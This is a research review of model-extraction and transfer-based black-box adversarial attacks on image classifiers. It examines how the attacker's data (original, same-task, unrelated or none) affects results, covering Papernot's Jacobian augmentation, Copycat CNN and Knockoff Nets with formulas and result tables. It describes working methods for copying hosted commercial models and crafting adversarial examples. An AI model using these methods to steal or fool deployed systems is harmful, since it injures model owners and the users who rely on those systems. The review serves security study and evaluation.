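# How the Attacker's Data Affects Model Extraction and Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks on Neural Networks

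## Substitute models and the data an attacker starts from

Model extraction and transfer attacks are two ways to attack a neural network without seeing inside it. In model extraction, the attacker sends inputs to the network, records what comes back and trains a copy on the results. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds a stand-in network, finds small changes to inputs that make the stand-in err, and submits the changed inputs to the original, which often errs on them too. The network under attack is the target model, and the copy or stand-in is the substitute model. (Many papers write "victim" and "surrogate".)

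An attacker needs data to train a substitute model, and the data available to the attacker varies widely across published attacks. In some, the attacker has the same images that the target's developers used. In others, the attacker starts with photographs of unrelated things, random words, or no real data at all. An attack's success rate means little unless the reader knows what data the attacker had.

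### Classifiers, training data and query interfaces

Most of this research concerns classifiers, which assign an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. A neural-network classifier computes a probability for every class and picks the most probable one. The probabilities depend on numbers called parameters, and a network can have millions of them. Developers set the parameters by training the network. They run labelled examples through it, measure the error with a formula called a loss function, and adjust the parameters in small steps that reduce the error.

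A network's training distribution is the range of inputs that could have appeared in its training set and how often each kind appears. For a network that finds crosswalks in satellite images of Europe, the distribution is satellite images of Europe. New images from this distribution are in-distribution data, and all other inputs are out-of-distribution. The network still assigns a class to out-of-distribution inputs. A crosswalk detector that receives a photograph of a cat has to return "crosswalk" or "no crosswalk", and several attacks exploit such answers.

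Outsiders usually reach such a network through a query interface. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the commercial version, machine learning as a service, in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*. A cloud provider hosts the model and hides its architecture and parameters, while customers send inputs and receive predictions, typically for a fee per query. The number of queries an attacker can make is the query budget.

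To train a substitute through the interface, the attacker gathers inputs x₁ to xₙ, sends each to the target and stores the answer. A new network then trains on the pairs. If pₖ(x) is the probability that the target gives to class k, and qₖ(x) the probability that the substitute gives, training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k} p_k(x_i)\,\log q_k(x_i),$$

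which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Some interfaces return only a hard label, the chosen class without probabilities. In that case pₖ is 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others.

### Two routes to a substitute

In extraction, the target labels the attacker's inputs. In a pure transfer attack, the attacker instead trains the substitute on data that someone else has labelled and sends the target nothing until the attack itself. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, defines transfer attacks this way, as attacks that work offline. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hospital model that estimates pain from facial expressions. A patient seeking drugs might want to fool the model but cannot send it test images.

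An attacker may extract a substitute through queries and then use it to make adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong. In *SoK*, a review of 164 attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) call attacks that use both a substitute and queries "hybrid".

An extraction attacker needs only inputs, because the target supplies the labels, and even an answer to an off-topic input may reveal something about the target's decision rules. A pure-transfer attacker gets no answers from the target, so whatever the substitute has in common with the target must come from the similarity of their data, tasks and architectures. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* when they tried to test the commercial models of large technology companies. They needed a dataset to train a substitute but "had no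 clue about the victim's dataset".

### Accuracy, fidelity and transfer rate

Write f(x) for the class that the target assigns to x, f̂(x) for the substitute's class and yᵢ for the true class of test input xᵢ. Over N test inputs,

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of inputs with } \hat f(x_i)=y_i}{N}, \qquad \text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{number of inputs with } \hat f(x_i)=f(x_i)}{N}.$$

A substitute's accuracy is the share of inputs it gets right, and its fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the target, whether or not the target is right. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) tie the two measures to different motives in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. A thief who wants a working model without paying to develop one cares about accuracy, while someone preparing a further attack wants fidelity, because the copy should share the target's mistakes.

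Ten pictures of cats and dogs are enough to pull the measures apart. Bold type marks an error.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| Target | cat | cat | cat | cat | **dog** | dog | dog | dog | dog | **cat** |
| Substitute A | **dog** | cat | cat | cat | cat | **cat** | dog | dog | dog | dog |
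| Substitute B | cat | cat | cat | **dog** | **dog** | dog | dog | dog | dog | **cat** |

Substitute A is as accurate as the target, at 80%, but makes its mistakes on different pictures, so its fidelity is only 60%. Substitute B is less accurate, at 70%, but its fidelity is 90%. If the target classifies a fraction a of the inputs correctly and the substitute a fraction b, fidelity lies between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|. Substitute A is at the lower limit and B is at the upper one. When both models are 95% accurate, fidelity cannot fall below 90%, so the two measures can look nearly interchangeable on easy benchmarks.

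Fidelity also depends on which inputs the tester picks. Jagielski and colleagues tested an attacker with the target's exact training set on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The extracted models agreed with the target on 93.4% of ordinary test images, 60.2% of random-noise images and 67.1% of adversarial examples, the altered inputs that transfer attacks depend on. Giving the substitute the target's own starting parameters and order of training examples raised agreement on ordinary images only to 93.7%, so even perfect data does not produce a perfect copy by training. *SoK* (2026), a separate review that covers attacks through model explanations, recommends testing on points from across the whole input space when a paper claims to have recovered a model's full function.

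The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples that fool the target, out of those that fool the substitute. With xᵢ′ for the altered version of xᵢ,

$$\text{Transfer rate} = \frac{\text{number of inputs with } \hat f(x_i')\neq \hat f(x_i) \text{ and also } f(x_i')\neq f(x_i)}{\text{number of inputs with } \hat f(x_i')\neq \hat f(x_i)}.$$

If eight of ten altered pictures fool the substitute and four of those eight also fool the target, the rate is 50%. Not all authors compute it this way. Zheng and colleagues count every altered input that changes the target's answer, whether or not it fooled the substitute. Richards and colleagues report the fall in the target's accuracy. The test for success is also stricter for a targeted attack, which must produce one particular wrong class, than for an untargeted attack, which can produce any wrong class.

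### Four levels of data knowledge

Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed how researchers design and evaluate extraction attacks on image classifiers. They sort the attacker's data into four levels:

- Original data comes from the same distribution as the target's training data.
- Same-task data (their term is "problem-domain") has the same subject but a different distribution.
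- Unrelated data ("non-problem-domain") fits neither the subject nor the distribution.
- With no data, the attacker trains the substitute on synthetic inputs only.

Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) had already used much the same division in *Copycat CNN*. In their crosswalk experiment, they trained the target on satellite images of Europe, so more images of Europe would be original data. Their same-task data showed America and Asia, and their unrelated data came from ImageNet and COCO, two large public collections of everyday photographs.

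The levels are not sharply separated. In another experiment by Correia-Silva and colleagues, the target classified pictures of objects such as animals and vehicles, and the "unrelated" photographs came from the same ImageNet and COCO collections, which contain many pictures of both. Oliynyk and colleagues found that some authors remove overlapping categories, while others report the overlap and leave it in. Oliynyk and colleagues classified all such cases as unrelated data because more than half of the samples in each were unrelated. Authors also disagree about what "data-free" means, since some attacks called data-free use real images to build the generator of synthetic ones.

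An attacker may have more to work with than data. Probabilities give the attacker more information than hard labels do, and some interfaces also return explanations of their predictions, which can reveal even more. Knowing the target's architecture helps too, because adversarial examples transfer better when the substitute has the same architecture. An attacker who starts from a pretrained model, which somebody else has trained on a large dataset, can benefit from that data without ever having held it.

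### What 47 papers assumed

Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers on copying the behaviour of machine-learning models and analysed the 47 that deal with image classifiers. They left out work that measures only transfer, so their counts apply to extraction. Few of the papers state their assumptions, so the reviewers had to infer most of them from the experiments.

They then defined 24 settings by combining the four data levels with three types of output (hard labels, probabilities, and explanations or gradients) and whether the substitute has the same architecture as the target. They consider comparisons fair only between attacks in the same setting, because an attacker who starts with more knowledge faces an easier problem. By that standard, very little of the literature is comparable. The most common setting, with unrelated data, hard labels and different architectures, has at most 11 papers.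 A quarter of the settings have no papers, and more than half have three or fewer. Papers in the same setting may still report different measures, since none of the three measures appears in all 47 papers. Transfer rates are the hardest to compare because the largest permitted change to an input ranged from 0.01 to 0.90 across the 12 papers that reported them, and larger changes fool models more easily.

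Same-task data was the least studied of the four levels, though Oliynyk and colleagues suspect it is the most practical for images. Suya and colleagues reached a similar view from the adversarial-example literature. They classified attacks by how much the attacker's data overlapped with the target's distribution (none, partial or complete) and whether it was enough to train a good model. None of the 164 attacks combined ample data with partial or no overlap. They call this perhaps the most relevant case in practice, because an attacker can collect large amounts of roughly similar data from the internet but can rarely sample from a company's private source. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), a benchmark of models that spot faked media, also assumes that real attackers rarely share the defender's data distribution.

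These are judgements about plausibility, and nobody in this group counted what data real attackers have. Oliynyk and colleagues list the overlap between attackers' data and deployed models' data as an open question. Some companies do train on public datasets, so an attacker could have the original data. Strong assumptions are also useful for testing defences, which should be planned for the worst case. Still, the reasoning seems sound to us as far as it goes, because similar data is easier to get than identical data, and experiments with the target's own dataset cannot show how much less effective an attack is with similar data.

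### When data counts as "original"

Oliynyk and colleagues report that authors disagree about how to classify the attacker's data when a researcher splits a public dataset in two, trains the target on one half and gives the attacker the other. Some count any sample from the target's training distribution as original data, which includes the attacker's half. Others count only the actual training examples as original and treat the held-out half as same-task data. Oliynyk and colleagues use the broader definition because a held-out half is far closer to the target's data than a separately collected dataset would be.

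That is a reasonable way to sort papers, but it puts quite different attackers under one heading:

| Experiment | What the attacker's substitute trains on | Level under the reviewers' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues, small-image tests | The target's training images, without their labels | Original |
| Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, baseline | A random subset of the target's training images | Original |
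| Richards and colleagues, full overlap | The same half of a dataset as the target | Original |
| Richards and colleagues, no overlap | The other half of that dataset | Original |
| Alecci and colleagues, different sources | Pictures of the same subject from another search engine | Same-task |

The papers use some terms loosely or in different senses. Shafran and colleagues say that they use "in-distribution" loosely. Their baseline attacker holds the training images, but they add that fresh images from the same distribution might serve the attacker just as well. Suya and colleagues use "complete overlap" for both the same data and new samples from the same distribution. For Richards and colleagues, "no overlap" can mean that the two models share no individual images, while for Suya and colleagues it means that the two distributions share neither content nor labels.

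An attacker who holds the target's own training images may get different results from one who holds fresh images, because a network usually fits its training images very closely. Its answers on them are close to the true labels, while its answers on fresh images include more mistakes. Querying with the training images therefore gives the attacker something near a clean labelled dataset, which helps the substitute's accuracy but reveals little about where the target goes wrong. Querying with fresh images gives noisier labels but may reveal more of the target's errors. The attacker's data budget, the number of distinct suitable inputs it holds, also matters and is separate from its query budget. Results from an experiment that gives the attacker half of the target's training images apply to an attacker with fresh images only if the two kinds of data turn out to be about equally useful.

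## The 2016 attack that began with a few seed images

By 2016 researchers knew that adversarial examples made on one network often fool another. But to build the first network, an attacker needed either inside knowledge of the target or a large labelled dataset. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) introduced an attack that needs neither. The attacker asks the target to label a set of mostly synthetic images, trains a substitute on those labels and makes adversarial examples on the substitute. Oliynyk and colleagues credit the paper as the first to use an extracted model in this way.

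### What the attacker had

The attack is untargeted, and the attacker sees only the target's hard labels. The attacker doesn't know the target's architecture or training data, but knows what kind of input it takes and what the classes are, which is enough to choose a suitable type of network for the substitute.

The attacker also has a small seed set of real inputs, such as ten pictures of each digit for a target that reads handwriting. The attacker cannot query every possible input, because a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible versions. Papernot and colleagues tried random (Gaussian) noise instead of seeds, but the substitutes failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like the target's normal inputs. The method did not work without some real images of the right subject, though nearly all the training inputs were synthetic and the paper's abstract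 describes them that way.

### Jacobian-based augmentation

The method for turning a few seeds into a training set is called Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. It runs in rounds:

1. The target labels every input in the current set.
2. The attacker trains the substitute on those labels.
3. For each input, the attacker calculates how the substitute's probability for the assigned label would change if each pixel became slightly brighter.
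4. Every pixel then moves by a fixed step in the direction given by the sign of that change, which produces one new input.
5. The new inputs join the old ones, and the next round begins.

The Jacobian is the table of derivatives that step 3 draws on, with one row per class and one column per pixel. If S_ρ is the set after ρ rounds, f(x) the target's label for x, and q_{f(x)}(x) the substitute's probability for that label, the update is

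$$S_{\rho+1} = S_\rho \,\cup\, \{\,x + \lambda\,\operatorname{sgn}\!\left(\nabla_x\, q_{f(x)}(x)\right) : x \in S_\rho\,\}.$$

The step size λ was 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so a pixel at 0.40 with a positive derivative moves to 0.50, and one at 0.70 with a negative derivative moves to 0.60. Pixels move this way because labels should help the substitute most where its output is changing. Papernot and colleagues say they designed the procedure to find the target's decision boundaries with few queries, not to maximize the substitute's accuracy.

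Each round doubles the set, so n seeds become n·2^ρ inputs after ρ rounds. A hundred seeds doubled six times give 6,400 inputs, of which 1.6% are real. Four more rounds would give 102,400. To slow this growth, Papernot and colleagues let the set double for the first σ rounds, then generated one new input from each of only κ randomly chosen inputs per round, for a total of n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ). With 100 seeds, σ = 3 and κ = 400, six rounds take 2,000 queries. A follow-up paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), uses the same refinement.

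Accounts of the method differ on the direction of the step. In the original formula, a positive λ raises the substitute's probability for the label. Two later papers that re-ran the attack, *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) and *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020), define the step using the gradient of the loss. A higher loss means a lower probability for the label, so the same positive λ moves the input towards another class. Papernot and colleagues also tried reversing the sign of λ every few rounds. After nine rounds, this raised a substitute's fidelity to a digit classifier from 78.01% to 89.28%. The direction therefore matters, and results reported under the method's name may come from somewhat different procedures.

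### Tests on hosted models and traffic signs

To make adversarial examples, Papernot and colleagues mainly used the fast gradient sign method, which changes an image x with true class y to

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}\!\left(\nabla_x L(x,y)\right),$$

where L is the substitute's loss and ε is the size of the change to each pixel. They counted every altered image that the target misclassified, whether or not it fooled the substitute.

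The first target ran on MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers on data its users uploaded. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 images from MNIST, a public set of handwritten digits, and got a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They did the same on Amazon's and Google's services, where accuracy was about 92%. They also trained their own traffic-sign classifier as a target, using 35,000 photographs from GTSRB, a German collection with 43 types of sign. The results below are for ε = 0.3, and the query counts follow from the doubling rule.

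| Target | Seeds | Queries | Altered images that the target misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind, digits | 150 from MNIST | 9,600 | 84.24% |
| MetaMind, digits | 100 drawn by hand | 6,400 | 78.72% |
| Amazon, digits | 100 from MNIST | 800 | 96.19% |
| Google, digits | 100 from MNIST | 800 | 88.94% |
| Own model, traffic signs | 500 or 1,000 from GTSRB | 32,000 or 64,000 | 64.24% to 69.03% |

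In the experiments on hosted services, only the architecture each company had chosen was hidden from the researchers. They had supplied the training data themselves, from a standard benchmark. Amazon's model turned out to be a logistic regression, a much simpler classifier than a deep network. The tests therefore show that hiding a model behind a query interface does not protect it, but they do not show how well the attack would work against a company's own model trained on private data.

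The rates also depend heavily on ε. Against a digit classifier that Papernot and colleagues trained locally, the attack succeeded on 22.35% of images at ε = 0.25 and 85.22% at ε = 0.5. Juuti and colleagues re-ran the attack on MNIST with changes limited to about 0.25 and measured a success rate of 24.4%. Random changes of the same size fooled their target on 7.5% of images, so the substitute made some difference, but the headline rate of 84% came from a large change on a simple task.

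Papernot and colleagues used more seed images for traffic signs because the images were larger and in colour. Doubling 1,000 seeds six times produces 64,000 images, more than the target had trained on, so using fewer real images does not always mean making fewer queries.

### Seeds from MNIST and digits drawn by hand

The 150 MNIST seeds came from the dataset's test portion, so the target had never trained on them, but they were in-distribution. To check whether the attack depended on in-distribution seeds, Papernot and colleagues made a same-task set by drawing ten examples of each digit with a laptop trackpad and converting them to MNIST's format. The table shows each substitute's accuracy on MNIST test images over successive rounds.

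| Rounds of augmentation | Inputs from MNIST seeds | Accuracy | Inputs from hand-drawn seeds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 24.86% | 100 | 18.70% |
| 1 | 300 | 41.37% | 200 | 19.89% |
| 2 | 600 | 65.38% | 400 | 29.79% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 74.86% | 800 | 36.87% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 80.36% | 1,600 | 40.64% |
| 5 | 4,800 | 79.18% | 3,200 | 56.95% |
| 6 | 9,600 | 81.20% | 6,400 | 67.00% |

Replacing the MNIST seeds with drawings lowered the substitute model's accuracy by 14.2 percentage points but lowered the transfer rate by only 5.5 points, from 84.24% to 78.72%. Papernot and colleagues conclude that the attack can work without any of the target's training data.

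The MNIST set had 50% more seeds than the hand-drawn set, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of where the seeds came from. The number of queries alone does not explain the accuracy gap, since the substitute with MNIST seeds was already at 79.18% with 4,800 inputs and the hand-drawn substitute reached only 67.00% with 6,400. The number of distinct seeds may explain some of the gap. The hand-drawn substitute was also still improving quickly when the experiment ended, while the MNIST substitute had levelled off after four rounds. There was only one substitute of each kind, so part of the 5.5-point difference in transfer could be chance.

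In both cases, the researchers altered MNIST test images to fool the target. They note that an attacker could start from any legitimate image, but they did not test the attack on altered drawings. They also did not repeat the comparison for traffic signs, where all the seeds came from GTSRB's own test set. The evidence that same-task seeds are nearly as good as in-distribution seeds therefore comes from a single experiment on handwritten digits, for which anyone can produce a passable seed set in a few minutes.

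Later tests suggest that real images help much more per query than synthetic images generated from them. Juuti and colleagues found that a substitute trained on 500 real MNIST images, with no augmentation, reached 93% fidelity, partly because its training settings were better tuned. The original method, with 100 real images and 102,300 synthetic ones, reached 95.1%. In *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018), also on MNIST, querying with real samples did better than Jacobian augmentation at every sample size, and random inputs produced a substitute no better than guessing.

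### How a poor copy can support a transfer attack

A substitute that misreads a third of all digits can still support an attack, because the fast gradient sign method uses only the direction in which each pixel should change. The substitute can get many of these directions right despite its classification errors.

The substitute can also be useful if it has the correct direction for only a small majority of the pixels. If the target is equally sensitive to all 784 pixels of a digit and the substitute has the correct direction for 60% of them, about 470 pixels push the target towards an error and 314 push it back. This leaves a fifth of the full effect, which may be enough to cause an error if ε is large.

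To check whether the directions agreed, Papernot and colleagues compared the signs of the two models' gradients over 10,000 MNIST test images. The signs were strongly correlated for all the substitutes they tested. Agreement was highest in the middle of the image, where the digit is, and it grew over the rounds. They offer this as an intuition for why the examples transfer, not a full explanation.

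It is less clear how closely transfer depends on accuracy. On traffic signs, a substitute with 60.12% accuracy transferred as well as or better than two with 71.42%, and Papernot and colleagues conclude from this that the two measures are not strongly correlated. However, their digit results for nine substitute architectures give a correlation of about 0.88, with accuracy ranging from 68.99% to 82.81% and transfer from 43.48% to 75.74%. Much of that correlation comes from three networks without convolutional layers (the layers that detect local patterns in an image), which did worst on both measures. A better-suited architecture seems to improve both accuracy and transfer, whereas extra seeds may improve only accuracy.

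Juuti and colleagues provide clearer evidence that a substitute with higher fidelity can produce adversarial examples that transfer less well. They tried two new ways of generating synthetic traffic signs, each with about 110,000 queries, and measured fidelity so that rare signs counted as much as common ones. Shifting the colours at random gave a substitute with 62.5% fidelity, but only 27.5% of its targeted adversarial examples worked on the target. Moving images towards randomly chosen classes gave a substitute with only 47.6% fidelity, but 84.8% of its targeted examples worked. An attacker may therefore need different synthetic data to copy the target than to fool it, even when starting from the same seeds.

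A perturbation direction that works well on the substitute also won't help the attacker if the target resists changes of that size. Papernot and colleagues trained a target digit classifier on adversarial examples with ε = 0.3. Examples of the same size crafted on the substitute fooled the substitute 93.55% of the time and the target 1.31% of the time.

### Results on harder datasets

Copies made this way get much worse as the task gets harder. Kariyappa and colleagues ran the attack with 100 seeds and six rounds against models trained on four datasets: Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures), SVHN (photographs of house numbers), GTSRB, and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). They also trained substitutes on random noise.

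| Target's dataset | Target's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy, seeds and augmentation | Substitute's accuracy, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.04% | 62.65% | 37.59% |
| SVHN | 95.25% | 17.16% | 77.68% |
| GTSRB | 97.43% | 12.80% | 18.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | 25.11% | 10.00% |

On SVHN and GTSRB, the seeded attack did worse than noise. Kariyappa and colleagues think this is partly because the synthetic images stayed too close to the seeds. Juuti and colleagues had seen something similar on MNIST, where fidelity on random inputs stopped improving at 6,400 queries. They suspect that repeated steps from the same image begin to overlap, so they produce few new points.

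The test was hard for the older method because it used only 100 seeds, about two for each of the 43 types of traffic sign, while Papernot and colleagues had used 500 or 1,000 seeds. However, the original traffic-sign accuracy was probably too high. GTSRB contains runs of up to 30 photographs of the same physical sign, and Juuti and colleagues point out that the 2016 experiment allowed photographs from the same run to appear in both the seeds and the test images. When they prevented this overlap and used ten seeds per type, the original method reached only 16.9% fidelity after about 110,000 queries.

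Even so, 41.1% of targeted adversarial examples from that substitute worked on the target. The harder task reduced the transfer attack's success much less than it reduced how well the substitute copied the target, which is consistent with the attack designers' goal.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) measured transfer in *ZOO*, using 150 seeds, five rounds and a substitute with the target's own architecture. With the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.4, untargeted attacks succeeded 40.6% of the time on MNIST and 76.1% on CIFAR-10, and targeted attacks 7.48% and 11.48%. Their alternative estimated the target's gradients without a substitute, by querying slightly different versions of an image, and its untargeted attacks succeeded every time on both datasets. But it needed the target's probabilities and many queries. Each step on an MNIST digit took 256 evaluations, with up to 3,000 steps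 allowed, whereas a finished substitute can produce any number of adversarial examples with no further queries. The researchers did not run the substitute attack on ImageNet's larger photographs because they judged that it would need too large a substitute and too much synthetic data.

Researchers have since moved to harder tasks. Zheng and colleagues benchmark 59 black-box attacks from 2017 to 2023 on CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet. Extraction researchers turned to larger pools of real images, as in Knockoff Nets, or to generated images. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) still calls the 2016 method "seminal", but researchers now use the method mainly as a baseline. For example, *DeepTracer* (2025) and *ComMark* (2025) both use it to test watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's behaviour that let an owner recognise a copy.

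Both papers describe the seeds as a small part of the target's original training data. This is a stronger assumption than Papernot and colleagues made, since their seeds were held-out test images or drawings. The difference may be slight on a simple task like MNIST, but no paper in this group measured it on a harder one.

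## Copying image classifiers with unrelated photographs

In 2018 two research groups tried extraction by sending the target large, varied collections of real photographs, most of them unrelated to its task. They used no seeds or synthetic images.

Correia-Silva and colleagues published first, with the Copycat CNN attack. They took adversarial examples as a sign that a network's behaviour extends well beyond the subject it was trained on, so a copy might be able to learn from images of other things too. They drew on about 3.4 million unrelated photographs from ImageNet and COCO, and used only the target's hard labels. Their copies of classifiers for facial expressions, everyday objects and satellite images of crosswalks reached at least 93.7% of the targets' performance. Further training on same-task images, which the target also labelled, raised the minimum to 98.6%. A copy of Microsoft's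 commercial emotion-recognition service reached at least 97.3% of the original's performance.

### Four targets and four sources of images

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, compared several sources of images against the same targets. Their attacker does not know the target's architecture, its training data or even what its classes mean, and sees only a list of probabilities for each image. They trained four targets:

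- Caltech-256 recognises 256 kinds of everyday object (23,300 training images).
- CUBS-200 recognises 200 species of bird (6,000 training images).
- Indoor-67 recognises 67 kinds of indoor scene (14,300 training images).
- Diabetic-5 grades diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale from retinal scans (34,100 training images).

Each target was a ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image network, trained from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The substitutes in the main comparison had the same architecture and the same pretrained starting weights.

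One attacker, included for reference, had the target's own training images without their labels. The others drew on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories, 550,000 photographs from OpenImages (a collection from the photo-sharing site Flickr), or a pool of 2.2 million images containing both collections and the training sets of all four targets. The attacker sent the target 60,000 images from each of these three pools, chosen either at random or by a learned method. The table gives accuracy on the target's test images.

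| Images sent to the target | Caltech-256 | CUBS-200 | Indoor-67 | Diabetic-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the target itself) | 78.8% | 76.5% | 74.9% | 58.1% |
| Target's training images | 82.6% | 70.3% | 74.4% | 54.3% |
| Combined pool, random | 76.6% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 48.9% |
| Combined pool, learned | 82.7% | 74.7% | 76.3% | 48.3% |
| ImageNet, random | 75.4% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 47.7% |
| ImageNet, learned | 76.2% | 69.7% | 69.9% | 44.6% |
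| OpenImages, random | 73.6% | 65.6% | 69.9% | 47.0% |
| OpenImages, learned | 74.2% | 70.1% | 70.2% | 47.7% |

With random photographs from ImageNet or OpenImages, the substitutes kept 81% to 96% of the target's accuracy. The target's own images always did better, by 2.3 to 9.0 percentage points, and required fewer queries. About 6,000 bird photographs from the training set produced a better bird classifier than 60,000 random ones from ImageNet. An attacker who can make many queries can therefore recover much, but not all, of the accuracy lost by using unrelated photographs.

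On Diabetic-5, the ImageNet substitute reaches 82% of the target's accuracy, but this ratio overstates the attack's success because it includes accuracy that guessing would achieve. The test set has five classes of equal size, so guessing scores 20%. The target scores 38.1 points above guessing and the substitute scores 27.7 points above it, which is 73% of the target's margin.

Random selection from the combined pool did little better than ImageNet alone, even though the pool contained every target's training set. Random queries rarely include those images. For example, the 6,000 bird photographs make up less than 0.3% of the pool, so 60,000 random queries would include only about 160 of them. When Orekondy and colleagues removed some of the target's images or classes from the pool, random selection did as well as before.

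### How unrelated the photographs were

Orekondy and colleagues counted how many of each target's classes also appeared as categories in the general collections:

| Collection | Caltech-256 | CUBS-200 | Indoor-67 | Diabetic-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 108 (42%) | 2 (1%) | 10 (15%) | 0 |
| OpenImages | 114 (44%) | 1 (0.5%) | 4 (6%) | 0 |

They call these figures lower bounds. For example, ImageNet has a "hummingbird" category, but it does not count towards the overlap with CUBS-200, which separates three species of hummingbird. ImageNet also has goldfinches, juncos, bramblings and chickadees. An attacker who queries a bird classifier with ImageNet is therefore using many photographs of birds, which makes the data much closer to same-task data than an overlap of 1% suggests.

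Diabetic-5 is the clearest test of unrelated data, since neither collection contains anything like a retinal scan. The substitutes also did worst there relative to the target. The unrelated data is probably not the only reason, because even the target's own training images produced a weaker copy on Diabetic-5 than on Caltech-256 or Indoor-67.

The substitutes learned even classes that were missing from the query pool. Orekondy and colleagues split the results by class and found that performance was better on classes in the pool but still above 70% on the others. When a substitute misclassified an image from a missing class, it often predicted a similar class, such as a different comic-book character from the one shown.

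### Choosing which photographs to send

Random selection wastes queries, for instance by sending many dogs to a bird classifier. The learned method tries to find useful categories as it goes. It relies on labels that come with the attacker's own photographs, such as "teapot", which need not match the target's classes. Each category z has a score H(z), and the method picks categories with a probability π(z) that rises with the score. It sends a few images from the chosen category, computes a reward r from the answers and updates the score:

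$$H(z) \leftarrow H(z) + \alpha\,(r-\bar r)\,(1-\pi(z)),$$

where r̄ is the average recent reward and α sets the size of the step. A category that earns more than the average becomes more likely to come up again. The reward can combine three quantities: the gap between the target's two highest probabilities, the variety of classes in its answers, and the substitute's error on the new images. A large gap suggests that the image resembles something the target trained on.

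Choosing queries rather than sampling them at random worked very well on the combined pool for three of the four targets. For CUBS-200, a copy trained on 10,000 chosen queries was as accurate as one trained on 60,000 random queries. Much of the gain came from finding the target's own training data. In the early rounds, the method mainly picked images from the bird training set, and when those ran out, it picked images from related categories such as ostriches.

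Learned selection mostly produced small gains when the pool did not contain the training set, between 0.3 and 4.5 points on the three targets other than Diabetic-5. Orekondy and colleagues write that it improved accuracy for every target, but their table shows Diabetic-5 losing 3.1 points with ImageNet. They explain that this target's predictions were confident for all images, so confidence did not indicate which images were useful.

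They also copied a commercial service that reports facial characteristics, for about $30 in query fees. The copies reached 76% to 82% of the service's accuracy on test faces that the researchers had labelled through the service and checked by hand. This result is weak evidence about unrelated data, because the service returns nothing for a picture without a face, so the researchers queried it with faces, which are same-task data. They used two collections of faces, and the more varied one produced the better copy.

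### Why a photograph of something else is informative

An interface that returns probabilities gives detailed output even for an unrelated picture. For one ImageNet photograph, the Caltech-256 target returned 46% floppy disk, 18% iPod and 6% CD. The labels are wrong, but the probabilities show which classes the target treats as similar and which visual features count towards each. The substitute was trained on outputs like this, without any photographs from a floppy-disk category, and it classified a picture of a real floppy disk correctly with 74% probability.

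A simplified case shows how much such answers can reveal. The last layer of a typical classifier takes a list of features h(x), which the earlier layers have computed from the image, and weighs them differently for each class. With weights w and a constant b for each class, the probabilities satisfy

$$\log\frac{p_k(x)}{p_j(x)} = (w_k-w_j)\cdot h(x) + (b_k-b_j).$$

If the attacker knew the features exactly, every image would give one linear equation for each pair of classes. A ResNet-34 has 512 features, so 513 images with sufficiently varied features would determine all the differences between weights, whatever the images showed.

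Real attackers do not know the features exactly, and training changes them. But in Knockoff Nets, the target and the substitute both started from ImageNet weights, so their features probably remained similar. If this account is roughly right, the attack should work less well when the target started from different weights than the substitute, when the interface returns only hard labels, or when the query images are all alike.

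### What happened under harder conditions

Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) tested all three conditions in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*. They first repeated the attack with 100,000 ImageNet photographs on three of the original targets and two new ones, one for GTSRB traffic signs and one for CIFAR-10. They later compared full probabilities with hard labels.

| Target (classes) | Target's accuracy | Substitute, first test | Substitute, later test with probabilities | Substitute, later test with hard labels |
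|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 (256) | 74.6% | 72.2% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| CUBS-200 (200) | 77.2% | 70.9% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Diabetic-5 (5) | 71.1% | 53.5% | 59.3% | 54.7% |
| GTSRB (43) | 98.1% | 94.8% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 94.6% | 88.2% | 71.1% | 53.6% |

The first test broadly confirmed the original results, except that the Diabetic-5 substitute kept 75% of the target's accuracy, compared with the 82% Orekondy and colleagues found. Atli and colleagues do not explain why the substitutes with full probabilities performed so differently in the two tests (70.9% and 54.8% for CUBS-200), so comparing the last two columns is safer than comparing results across tests.

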